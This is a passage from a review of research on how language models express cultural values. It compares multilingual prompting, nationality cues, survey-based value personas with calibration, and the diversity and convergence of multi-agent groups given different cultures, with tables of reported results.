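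This distance does not measure cultural difference. Reasoning in Chinese hardly increased the variety of replies, although Chinese values differ a good deal from American or British ones. Norwegian increased it far more, and Occitan, a regional language spoken mainly in southern France, increased it more than French. A better explanation may be how much text in each language the models were trained on. Alibaba's Qwen models were surely trained on a great deal of Chinese and very little Occitan, and their replies may be less fixed in a language that was rare in training. Xu and Zhang do not test this explanation, and Malay fits it poorly unless the models benefit from the closely related Indonesian.

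Reasoning in other languages lowered the average quality of replies slightly, by 1.0 to 2.2 points on GPT-4o mini's ratings from 0 to 100. Some combinations did worse, such as the DeepSeek model reasoning in Hebrew, which scored 89.2 compared with 95.8 in English. The ratings cover relevance, clarity and grammar but not factual accuracy. The quality scores printed for the Qwen models on a second set of 100 requests are identical to those for the first set, to two decimal places and in every language. This is presumably a copying error, so for these models the ratings are evidence on only one of the two sets.

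Using a different language for each of the 15 replies usually worked about as well as the best single language, or slightly better. For Qwen3-8B, it gave 43.7% distinct replies, compared with 28.6% in English and 41.3% in Hebrew. No single language was essential, since leaving one out lowered the score by only 2.7% on average. With about 100 languages to draw from, the advantage over a single language kept growing up to 200 replies.

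### The World Values Survey comparison

Xu and Zhang then applied the method to 282 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered every question 15 times under each of five conditions:

- reasoning in English at temperature 0.6
- the same at temperature 1.0
- the same as the first, with the added instruction "Please try to provide a novel answer"
- multilingual prompting, with the question in 15 languages
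- mixed reasoning, with an English question and 15 languages of reasoning

Multilingual prompting here seems to have meant only translating the question with Google Translate, without the cultural cues that Wang and colleagues consider necessary. The scores are normalised entropies.

| Model | English | Temperature 1.0 | "Novel answer" | Multilingual prompting | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
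| Qwen3-8B | 0.400 | 0.390 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.316 | 0.327 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.401 | 0.436 | 0.534 | 0.461 | 0.504 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.547 | 0.672 | 0.733 |

Mixed reasoning gave the most varied answers with three of the four models. Xu and Zhang write that it is consistently the best, but with Qwen3-32B, asking for a novel answer produced more variety. This exception matters because the request contains no cultural information, and an option that a model picks for its novelty is unlikely to be anyone's considered view on divorce or trust.

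The comparison also includes no human reference, so it cannot show whether 0.733 is too narrow or too wide. The results do not show which language led to which answer, so it is unknown whether the answers that followed Russian reasoning resemble those of Russians. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that entropy is only a proxy for cultural pluralism and that real applications often require alignment with particular cultures.

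Mixed reasoning scored highest with all four models on a separate set of 402 questions about everyday life in different countries, where the score measures how many countries the answers cover. As with the Chinese names, the case for using several languages is stronger for cultural knowledge than for cultural values.

### Prompt language or an explicit nationality

A direct test needs human answers from the countries where people speak each language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared ten models with people in eleven countries, using 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire. First-language speakers checked and corrected the translations. The comparison covers three kinds of prompt:

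- in the country's main language, with an instruction to reply as a human
- in that language, with an instruction to reply as a person from that country
- in English, with the same instruction about the country

Answers to a prompt with none of these instructions were hard to interpret because the models switched between answering for people and answering for themselves. GPT-4, for example, sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes said it was not important at all because an AI does not need any. Other tests that leave out such instructions may count this switching as diversity of values.

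Changing only the prompt's language changed the answers about as much as naming a nationality in an English prompt. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) measures how much the answers differ between the eleven versions. On the World Values Survey, it averaged 0.16 across languages and 0.18 across nationalities, compared with 0.21 among the real countries. On Hofstede's questions, language had the larger effect (0.21, against 0.15 for nationality).

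But the answers did not move equally well in the right direction. For each question, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté calculated the correlation across countries between the models' average answers and people's. They left out World Values Survey questions on which countries barely differ, and used Hofstede's six dimensions instead of his individual questions. These are the averages:

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
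|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language and nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English and nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the nationality in English gave the best match on both surveys. Adding the local language made the match worse, so translation seems to introduce differences that are mostly unrelated to those between countries. When only the language changed, the models' answers about the importance of knowing about science in daily life varied almost twice as much as those of real countries (0.42 against 0.22), but their correlation with the countries' answers was slightly negative. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable divides real countries more than any other in the set, with a coefficient of 0.59, but changing the language produced a coefficient of only 0.10.

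Poor translation is unlikely to explain these results. The official versions of the survey differ in places. For example, the German question about casual sex specifies fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners. But German respondents answered the same wording, so it should, if anything, have helped the German prompts match their answers.

### Answers that match the wrong country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared whole profiles, meaning the pattern of a model's answers to 23 World Values Survey questions. The table shows the average correlation, across the ten models, between each profile and that of the country it was supposed to represent.

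| Country | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Germany | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
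| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The prompts contributed little to the high figures for Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, because the models' answers resembled these four countries' almost regardless of the prompt's language or the nationality they were asked to adopt. Answers to prompts in Chinese correlated at 0.38 with China's and 0.81 with Germany's. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with India's and 0.72 with those of the United States.

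A fairer measure compares how closely the answers matched a country's when the prompt was aimed at that country with how closely they matched when it was aimed at one of the others. Using the country's language raised the correlation by 0.08 on average, and naming the nationality raised it by 0.16, in either language. Russian prompts that named no nationality gave answers less like those of Russians than prompts in the other languages did.

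Combining the local language with the nationality was clearly better than English for China, India and Turkey, and clearly worse for Egypt and Russia. These differences are unlikely to be noise from repeated sampling, because the last two columns for the United States come from separate runs of identical English prompts and differ by only 0.01. Anyone who wants answers that represent a particular country would therefore have to test both versions against that country's survey data.

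These models date from 2024 or earlier. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on Hofstede's questionnaire and compared their answers with scores for the United States and China. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Switching from English to Chinese prompts brought the answers 15.2% closer to China's scores. Specifying a Chinese perspective in English prompts brought them 29.8% closer. Doing both works out at 21.5%, so translation again weakened the effect of naming the country.

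When the prompts were in Chinese, GPT-4.1 came within 15 points of China per dimension, on average. GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models never came within 20 points, and both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under every prompt, although a Chinese company made them. All these distances are uncertain, because Hofstede's formulas include constants that researchers choose. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté note that nobody has published the constants behind the human scores, and conclude that only relative comparisons are meaningful.

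### Cultural values or a disturbed model

On average, a model's answers in a country's own language are slightly closer to that country's opinions than its answers in other languages, so language carries some information about values. The gain is small compared with how much the answers change between languages, and most of that change is not toward the speakers' own opinions.

Luther and Brown separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of the requested perspective by pairing each language with the other country's perspective. English prompts with a Chinese perspective moved the answers a long way towards China. Chinese prompts with an American perspective moved them only 1.5% closer to the United States than Chinese prompts alone, and left them further away than plain English prompts did. The instruction therefore could not undo the influence of the Chinese language. Overall,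 answers to Chinese prompts were further from the United States and closer to China than answers to English prompts, as expected if a prompt's language affects the values a model expresses.

Uncertainty could also explain this result. A model that is less certain in Chinese might choose the middle of the scale more often, which could bring its scores nearer to China's. Testing more countries with the same mismatched design would help to check this. If Japanese prompts pulled the answers towards Japan and Turkish ones towards Turkey, whatever nationality the prompt named, uncertainty could not explain the pattern.

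The evidence so far suggests that changing the language of a value question mainly shifts a model's answers in ways unrelated to culture, with a weak cultural effect that varies by model and country. Asking in several languages can still help someone who wants more ideas, or correct facts about other countries. But a model's answer in Turkish is not good evidence of what people in Turkey think, and it may be further from their views than an English answer from a model told to reply as a Turkish person.

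## Respondents built from real survey profiles

An English prompt that names a nationality still gives every simulated respondent from that country the same description, so nothing in it would make their answers differ. Adding an age, sex or ethnic group makes the descriptions differ but adds little useful information. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which such attributes explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Some researchers therefore build personas from real people's survey answers.

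### What happens when a prompt names a country or group

When a user asks in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answers orange, the usual colour in America. When the question mentions Japan, it answers green, the usual colour there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in seven models. The models chose between an American answer and a local one, for example when picking the more likely of two first names. An English question that began "I live in Turkey" got more local answers than the same question in Turkish without that sentence. Across models and languages, the difference was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 in one case.

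Naming the country also made longer replies more alike. Five models wrote 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with the country either named or implied only by the language. Naming the country raised the average cosine similarity between stories for every model, for example from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B. The increases were small, and GPT-4o's (from 0.317 to 0.324) was within the margin of error. A language model judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the prompt named the country.

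As an alternative, Veselovsky and colleagues suggest steering, which alters a model's internal calculations instead of its prompt. They took the average difference between the model's internal vectors for prompts with and without a country, and added it while the model wrote. Gemma's Turkish stories had a similarity of 0.396 with no country, 0.434 with the country named and 0.411 with steering. But steering also changed the content less. The share of local answers on first names was 61% with no country, 91% with the country named and 74% with steering, so steering may preserve variety partly because it is a weaker intervention.

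The narrowing can be severe for opinions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated Korean citizens with a human survey. On a two-option question about environmental priorities, 68% of people chose the first option. A model told only to answer as a Korean citizen chose it 100% of the time, and adding demographic details lowered this only to 95%. The full personas split more evenly on a question about the means of environmental policy, but those aged 60 and over were the least likely of any age group to choose the first option (32%). In the survey, people of that age chose it slightly more often than those aged 19 to 29.

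In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) examined demographic labels in more detail. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared these people's free-text answers to nine questions with answers from four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

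The models' answers were often closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson applied six measures of similarity to each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per group. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group in American society, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In a reply about immigration, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The proposed explanation is that people rarely state their identity in what they write, so a model learns what an identity label means mostly from text about the group, much of it written by outsiders. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

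The models also made each group look more uniform than it is. When the researchers sorted the replies into five categories, 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three, and people's answers were more varied on nearly every measure. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense and still did not match the human range of meanings. Random personal details, such as owning a cat called George, generally produced more distinct answers than demographic labels, which makes them a better choice for someone who only wants a wide range of ideas. Star signs also did well with one model.

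### Turning survey answers into personas

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found similar problems on the Inglehart-Welzel map. When they asked Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical person, its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country, and they were much more tightly clustered than real people's answers.

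Their method replaces these labels with the values of actual respondents to the World Values Survey:

1. For each possible answer to the ten questions behind the map, a language model writes one sentence that begins with "You" and describes a person who would give that answer.
2. The researchers draw respondents from the survey sample of the target country. For each one, they put together the ten sentences that match that person's answers.
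3. The model receives this persona, an instruction to answer as someone in that country with those values, and a question that is not among the ten.
4. Instead of sampling one answer, the researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each option.
5. They average these probabilities over all the personas to predict the country's distribution.

In an invented example, one Ghanaian respondent considers God very important and abortion never justifiable, while another cares little about religion and finds abortion often justifiable. On the divorce question, the model gives the answer "never justifiable" a probability of 60% for the first persona and 10% for the second. With only these two personas, the prediction for Ghana would be the average, 35%.

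Predictions were significantly worse without the instruction that the sentences shouldn't suggest more than the survey answer reveals. Opposing homosexuality, for instance, doesn't make someone conservative about everything. Listing the respondent's survey answers as examples, without turning them into sentences, also worked much less well. Wang, Ren and colleagues object in *ExpertIVS* that combining survey answers in a prompt loses the coherence of a person's values, and the same objection applies to separate sentences.

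### Widening the spread without moving the average

Even with value personas, the predicted answers varied much less than people's. A higher temperature would widen them, but it also pulls the average answer towards the middle of the scale. If most people consider bribery never justifiable, the model would then make the population look more tolerant of it. Abels and colleagues correct for this with a second factor:

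q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β r_k)

Here T is the temperature, p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's number on the scale, and q_k is the probability after rescaling. The factor exp(β r_k) shifts probability towards one end of the scale, and a program searches for the β that restores the original average.

The table shows an invented example with four options and a temperature of 2, for which β is about −0.21.

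| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.81 | 0.29 |
| Temperature only | 30.6% | 51.1% | 12.2% | 6.1% | 1.94 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated | 36.6% | 49.8% | 9.7% | 3.9% | 1.81 | 0.58 |

Calibration doubles the variance here and leaves the average unchanged. Finding the right temperature, T, requires human data. For each test question, Abels and colleagues choose T using only the human answers to the other test questions.

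### Results in ten countries

The tests covered twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and several small open ones. The 35 questions covered subjects such as religion, confidence in institutions, divorce and democracy. Nine of the countries lie at the edges of the cultural map, and the United Kingdom serves as a well-represented Western case. The error is the gap between the predicted and the real average answer, as a percentage of the scale's length. The figures are averages over the twelve models.

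| Country | Typical person | Country named | Demographic persona | Value persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.4% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Iceland | 12.5% | 15.7% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
| Sweden | 12.9% | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
| Japan | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.3% | 11.2% |
| Taiwan | 15.4% | 15.4% | 13.8% | 9.9% |
| Colombia | 17.0% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 10.8% |
| Puerto Rico | 17.1% | 17.2% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
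| Moldova | 19.1% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Ghana | 21.0% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Jordan | 21.3% | 17.0% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Average | 16.4% | 15.4% | 13.8% | 10.8% |

Value personas had the lowest average error in every country and with every model. Predictions improved most for Ghana, followed by Jordan and Puerto Rico, and the gap between the best and worst predicted countries was about half as large as with demographic personas. Naming only the country made predictions worse for Iceland and Sweden, much as it had for Finland in the test by Tao and colleagues. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* likewise reports that country cues often shift answers substantially, but not always towards those of the real population.

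The remaining error is still considerable. On a ten-point question, 10.8% is about one point, and countries' real averages typically differ by only a point or two on such questions.

Abels and colleagues measure diversity as the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance possible on the scale. They show the results in box plots and don't give averages. Value personas brought diversity closer to the human reference than country prompts did, but it remained well below the reference with all the models. Calibration removed most of the remaining gap. It could not affect the errors in the table because it is designed to leave the average answers unchanged.

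### New questions or restated answers

None of the 35 test questions is among the ten used to build the personas, but about a quarter are closely related to one of the ten, which makes the test easier than one on unrelated topics. The ten include the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion and homosexuality, happiness, and whether the respondent has signed a petition. The related test questions include the importance of religion, attendance at services, the justifiability of divorce and suicide, life satisfaction, and taking part in boycotts and demonstrations.

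Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, point out that if a profile contains an answer equivalent to the test question, the model can retrieve the answer instead of predicting it. Value personas don't contain such equivalent answers, and they beat country prompts on most questions, including many that aren't closely related to anything in the profile. A more serious gap is that the comparison includes only prompting methods. An ordinary statistical model could also learn from other countries' data how the ten answers relate to views on divorce or democracy. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the language model contributes beyond the survey data it receives.

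Studies that follow the same people provide a stricter test. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults from interviews and surveys, and screened the test questions for overlap with the interview. Hou and Wang report the following figures from the paper's latest revision. The simulations matched 60.4% of people's answers to the US General Social Survey when given only demographics, and 72.8% when given interview and survey information. People who took the survey twice matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

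In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain in predicting individuals' answers in a Dutch panel. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and predicted the same people's later answers to different questionnaires. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background information such as age and income, and 53.1% with a summary of past answers plus the most relevant ones. The match to the distribution of answers to each question improved much more, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence falling from 0.530 to 0.306. A method can therefore match a population's spread of opinion more closely without predicting individuals' answers much better. Politics, values and religion were among the best-predicted subjects, while rare answers and questions on which people varied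 widely were the hardest to predict.

### Populations without a survey

Building value personas requires a sample of real respondents from the target population, and calibrating the temperature requires human answers. The gains for Ghana and Jordan were so large because the World Values Survey had already interviewed people there. The method can't be used for a country or minority that no survey covers.

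In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tested substitutes for the missing data on American surveys. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys, then predicted how groups such as women or Democrats would answer. On the General Social Survey, predictions from a prompt that named only the group had a total variation distance of 0.151 from the group's real answers. Predictions from personas based on outside sources were less accurate, with distances of 0.163 to 0.192.

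Part of the problem was that the model had to guess each person's age, sex or politics from the data and often guessed wrong. Supplying the true details improved the best of these results to 0.154, still no better than the simple label. Personas built from the target survey itself beat the label when they drew on at least 40% of its questions. With 80%, they had a lower distance than the label in all three random splits of the questions (for example, 0.111 against 0.131). These results are for one country, and borrowing profiles from a neighbouring country would add the risk that its people hold different values.

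### Real disagreement or noise of the right size

Calibration can match the human variance without adding any disagreement between personas. As the paper writes it, the formula adjusts one persona's probabilities at a time and keeps that persona's average answer fixed, so the differences between the personas' averages don't change. All the added variance comes from each persona giving less predictable answers.

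Suppose the religious half of a population answers 2 on the divorce question and the secular half answers 8, which gives a variance of 9. If a model's personas for the two groups average 4 and 6, the difference between them contributes a variance of only 1. Calibration can bring the total to 9 by adding a variance of 8 within each persona, but the religious persona would then sometimes give a very permissive answer and the secular one a very strict answer. Real people waver too, but much less than that in this example.

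Calibration also cannot add opposing groups that are missing from the model's answers. If a persona's probabilities are symmetrical around the middle of the scale, β is 0 and only the temperature matters. Temperature never changes how the options rank by probability, so a single peak in the middle stays there even if the real population is divided.

Each persona comes from a real respondent who also answered the test questions, so comparing the personas' answers with those of the respondents would directly test whether the personas disagree in the same way as the respondents do. Abels and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they caution that better predictions for a population do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

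Richer profiles have not solved the problem elsewhere. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared its predictions with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The simulated answers varied too little on 154 of 164 outcomes. Their average correlation with the real answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for personas that contained only demographics, but they were no closer to the real answers on average. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports more progress on attitudes to retirement. Using about 175 real answers per person reduced the distance from the human distribution by 29%, although the simulated answers still clustered too closely around the average.

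Calibrating such simulations would correct their spread but weaken their link to individuals. If the simulated answers have half the human standard deviation and a correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, adding enough random variation to match the human spread lowers the correlation to 0.10. Because the random variation is independent across questions, it also weakens the relationships between a respondent's answers. These losses may be acceptable when predicting how many people in a country hold each view, but the uncalibrated answers are better evidence of which people hold them.

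## Groups of agents given different cultures

Value personas aim to reproduce the opinions of one country at a time, but some uses require several cultures at once, such as a panel of simulated advisers on a policy that affects many countries. Each adviser is an agent, meaning a model that has its own instructions and may also read what other agents write. *Beyond Alignment*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, measures the "system-level value diversity" of such a group, meaning how much its agents' answers differ.

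The main test has five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The prompt tells each agent that it is a respondent from its country and should answer according to that culture's typical values. It gives no age, sex or personal history. Each agent answers 223 questions from the World Values Survey, and all five run on the same model. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with 18 models.

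### Pairwise and structural diversity

The distance between agents i and j, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

d_ij = 100 × √( Σ (x_i − x_j)² / Σ Δ² ),

where x_i and x_j are the two agents' answers to a question, Δ is the largest possible gap on that question, and both sums run over all the questions. Pairwise diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs of agents.

Structural diversity uses only some of the pairs. It is the average length of the links in the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of N − 1 links that connects all N agents with the smallest total distance.

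In an invented example, three agents answer two questions with five options each. Agent A answers 1 to both, and agent C answers 5 to both. The table shows the scores for two possible versions of agent B.

| Agent B's answers | A to B | B to C | A to C | Pairwise diversity | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 17.7 | 88.4 | 100 | 68.7 | 53.0 |
| 1 and 5 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 100 | 80.5 | 70.7 |

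In both rows, the tree leaves out the longest link, from A to C. In the first row, B is nearly a copy of A, but the pairwise score is still fairly high because it counts the distance to C twice, from A and from B. The structural score counts that distance only once, so near-copies add less to it.

Both scores give much more weight to questions with long scales, such as the ten-point questions on divorce or abortion, than to four-point ones. The formula adds up the squared gaps before dividing, so complete disagreement contributes 81 to the sum on a ten-option question and 9 on a four-option question.

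### A human reference made of modal answers

The best group of agents on a single model scored 36.12, compared with the human reference of 44.07 for the five countries. Newer models often scored lower than older ones, and GPT-5.4 scored only 25.06.

Xu and colleagues also tested all 11,628 possible groups of five from 19 countries, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most diverse group scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model, and most groups scored between 20 and 30. As they increased the number of agents, up to 19, the groups fell further short of people.

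The paper concludes that these systems have much less value diversity than human societies. However, its human baseline uses only the most common answers from each country, so it captures diversity between cultures but not within them.

Modal answers are also an unreliable measure of the differences between countries. Suppose 31% of people in one country answer 1 on the divorce question and 29% answer 10, while in another country the shares are reversed. The countries hardly differ, but their modal answers are at opposite ends of the scale. An agent that answered 5 for both countries would be close to both averages and would contribute nothing to the diversity score. Some of the gap between 36.12 and 44.07 may come from such cases. A second reference, based on national averages, would show how much.

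Xu and colleagues also compared diversity with alignment, which measures how closely each agent's answers match its own country's modal answers. The correlation across the 18 models was −0.12, and they treat the two as largely unrelated. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37. The data are therefore consistent with either a substantial trade-off, like the one that can appear when developers train models on survey answers, or a moderate positive relation.

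The alignment and diversity scores can't be fully independent. If every agent matched its country exactly, the group's diversity would equal the human reference. The reverse doesn't hold, because swapping the Brazilian and Chinese agents' answers would leave diversity unchanged but make alignment much worse. A diversity score is therefore most useful when the group's alignment is also known.

### How much of the score is sampling noise

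A model may give different answers to the same prompt, and the formula counts these differences too. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues assigned all five agents to China, so that their answers could differ only by chance. Across nine models, pairwise diversity ranged from 4.57 to 15.21, and structural diversity from 3.83 to 14.28.

If the random differences are independent of the cultural ones, they add to the squared distance, so these figures cannot simply be subtracted from the main scores. A score of 36.12 with noise of 15.21 would be √(36.12² − 15.21²), or 32.8, without the noise. Xu and colleagues make no correction and report the noise scores only for comparison. If agents for other countries are about as noisy as the Chinese ones, a rough correction over the whole range of noise would lower the best score to between 32.8 and 35.8, and GPT-5.4's to between 19.9 and 24.6.

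The human reference contains little noise of this kind, so the real shortfall is probably larger than the reported one. The ranking of models is less certain, because two models that both score 25 could differ by almost five points once the noise is removed. A newer model that answers more consistently will score lower than an older, less consistent one, even if it separates the five cultures equally well. Without a noise estimate for each model, the finding that newer models are less diverse can't be interpreted as a loss of cultural difference.

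### Mixing different models

The five agents can run on different models, and 18 models and five countries allow almost 1.9 million assignments. The most diverse mixed group scored 1.65 points higher on diversity than the most diverse single-model group, and the best-aligned mixed group scored 1.51 points higher on alignment than the best-aligned single-model group. A balanced mixture scored 3.18 points higher on diversity and 1.21 points higher on alignment than a similar single-model group, but that group was not the best single-model group on either score.

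These gains are small next to a shortfall of eight points or more, and part of them may be luck. The best of so many combinations will tend to be one whose random errors happened to raise its score, so it needs a retest on fresh answers. Mixing models also adds differences that have nothing to do with culture. If one model tends to pick answers at the ends of a scale and another tends to pick the middle, their agents' answers will differ even when both answer as Chinese respondents. The noise check used one model at a time, so it couldn't detect this, but a version with five Chinese agents on five different models would. The rise in alignment does suggest that mixing models adds more than noise.

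Mixing helps in other group tasks too. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents that develop ideas together. Over 20 topics, a group of equals that mixed different models produced more varied ideas than any group built on a single model. Ideas are easier to judge by their variety than values are, since an unusual idea can be useful even if nobody held it before.

### What happens when agents see one another's answers

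So far, the agents had answered alone. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues showed each agent the other four agents' answers to a question, labelled by culture, before it answered again. They told the agent only that it "may consider" these answers, which were numbers without reasons. According to social identity theory, developed by the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner, contact with outsiders can make people stress what sets their own group apart. Xu and colleagues asked whether the agents would do the same.

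Instead, every system lost diversity after one round, by 1.27 points on average. Alignment generally rose, but by much less. Over five rounds, Claude Opus 4.7's diversity stayed at its level after the first round, while that of many other systems kept falling. No system regained its original diversity.

Less noise could explain a fall as small as 1.27. If a model's score is 25 and its noise is 8, removing all the randomness would lower the score by about 1.3 points, even if the agents' typical answers stayed the same. Seeing four other answers might well make a model's replies more predictable, which would also bring them slightly closer to the modal answers, as happened here. This explanation fits the first round better than the continued decline in later rounds. Repeating the all-Chinese check after the exchange would test it.

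In longer discussions, agents usually also see their own earlier statements, so their views may drift even if nobody else says anything. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separated this drift from the influence of other agents by running every group twice, once in discussion and once with each agent reading only its own previous text. The 25 agents had occupations such as nurse or accountant instead of nationalities. They started with opinions spread evenly for and against, and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or party politics for ten rounds. A separate model rated the position in each text.

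The agents working alone lost 44% of the variance in their opinions, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. The prompts may have caused some of this loss, since only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Agents lost more variance when they discussed their opinions, averaging 86% when every agent read all the others, and 70% and 82% in two sparser networks. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variance than the same agents did alone.

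Opinions became more extreme on average instead of settling on a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent with an opinion ended on the same side. The most effective countermeasure had each agent answer twice, once with each side's arguments first, and change its position only if both answers moved in the same direction. It kept more variance than ordinary discussion in 84 runs, but average variance still fell from 0.573 to 0.226. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

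Newer and larger models behave less uniformly. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds and measured their views with a six-item questionnaire after each round. The table shows the standard deviation of the agents' final views, which were scored from −1 to 1. Every group started at 0.47.

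| Model | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The range of views narrowed between the start and end of the discussion with all four models, most of all with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but the control runs show that discussion was not always the cause. The Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as far by themselves, and the Claude Sonnet 5 agents kept more of their disagreement with discussion than without it.

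The result also depends on how firmly the personas commit to a side. With ten strongly opposed personas, every Claude Opus 5 agent kept to its side when there was no discussion, but 40% had changed sides after a discussion. GPT-4.1's two camps stayed apart with or without discussion. These figures come from a few runs per model on economic policy, so they may not hold for questions about religion or family.

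This kind of drift is less of a concern in the five-country experiment. In the prompts Xu and colleagues print, an agent sees the others' answers but not its own, so a control round without those answers would just repeat the original question. A more useful control would show the agents invented answers that don't come from any culture. If the agents moved just as strongly toward these numbers, the convergence would have little to do with cultural exchange.

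### Voting on a public budget

Xu and colleagues used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, to test whether diversity in survey answers affects group decisions. They had GPT-5.5 write 13 projects, one for each topic area of the World Values Survey, ranging from a festival of religious heritage to a network of security cameras. Each of the five agents in a group chose four projects and repeated the vote 20 times, for 400 votes per group. The study compared the least and most diverse groups of five countries.

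With Claude Opus 4.7, the less diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the more diverse group spread them over many more. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same tendency. Xu and colleagues caution that the two groups consist of different countries, so the comparison doesn't show that diversity caused the difference. The result is also not very surprising, because the researchers picked the groups by their answers to the survey and then had them vote on projects based on the same survey's topics.

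No real voters took part, so it is unknown which group came closer to what people in those countries would fund. An earlier experiment, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), did include human votes. It gave 180 simulated voters the same ballot of 24 city projects that 180 university students had filled in for a study set in Zurich. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Their votes tended to be less varied than the students', and changing the temperature to add variety worsened the match with the students. Personas based on the students' stated interests, such as a strong preference for transport projects, improved the match. The order of the projects on the ballot also affected the models' votes, which is a reason to shuffle the list in any such test.

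Diverse values may help a group only up to a point. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of 4 to 30 agents that talked freely and then proposed rules for their community. Groups with mixed values kept their values more stable and wrote more original rules than groups with uniform values, but the most diverse groups became unstable. The agents all ran on one model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

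### Debate about questions with a right answer

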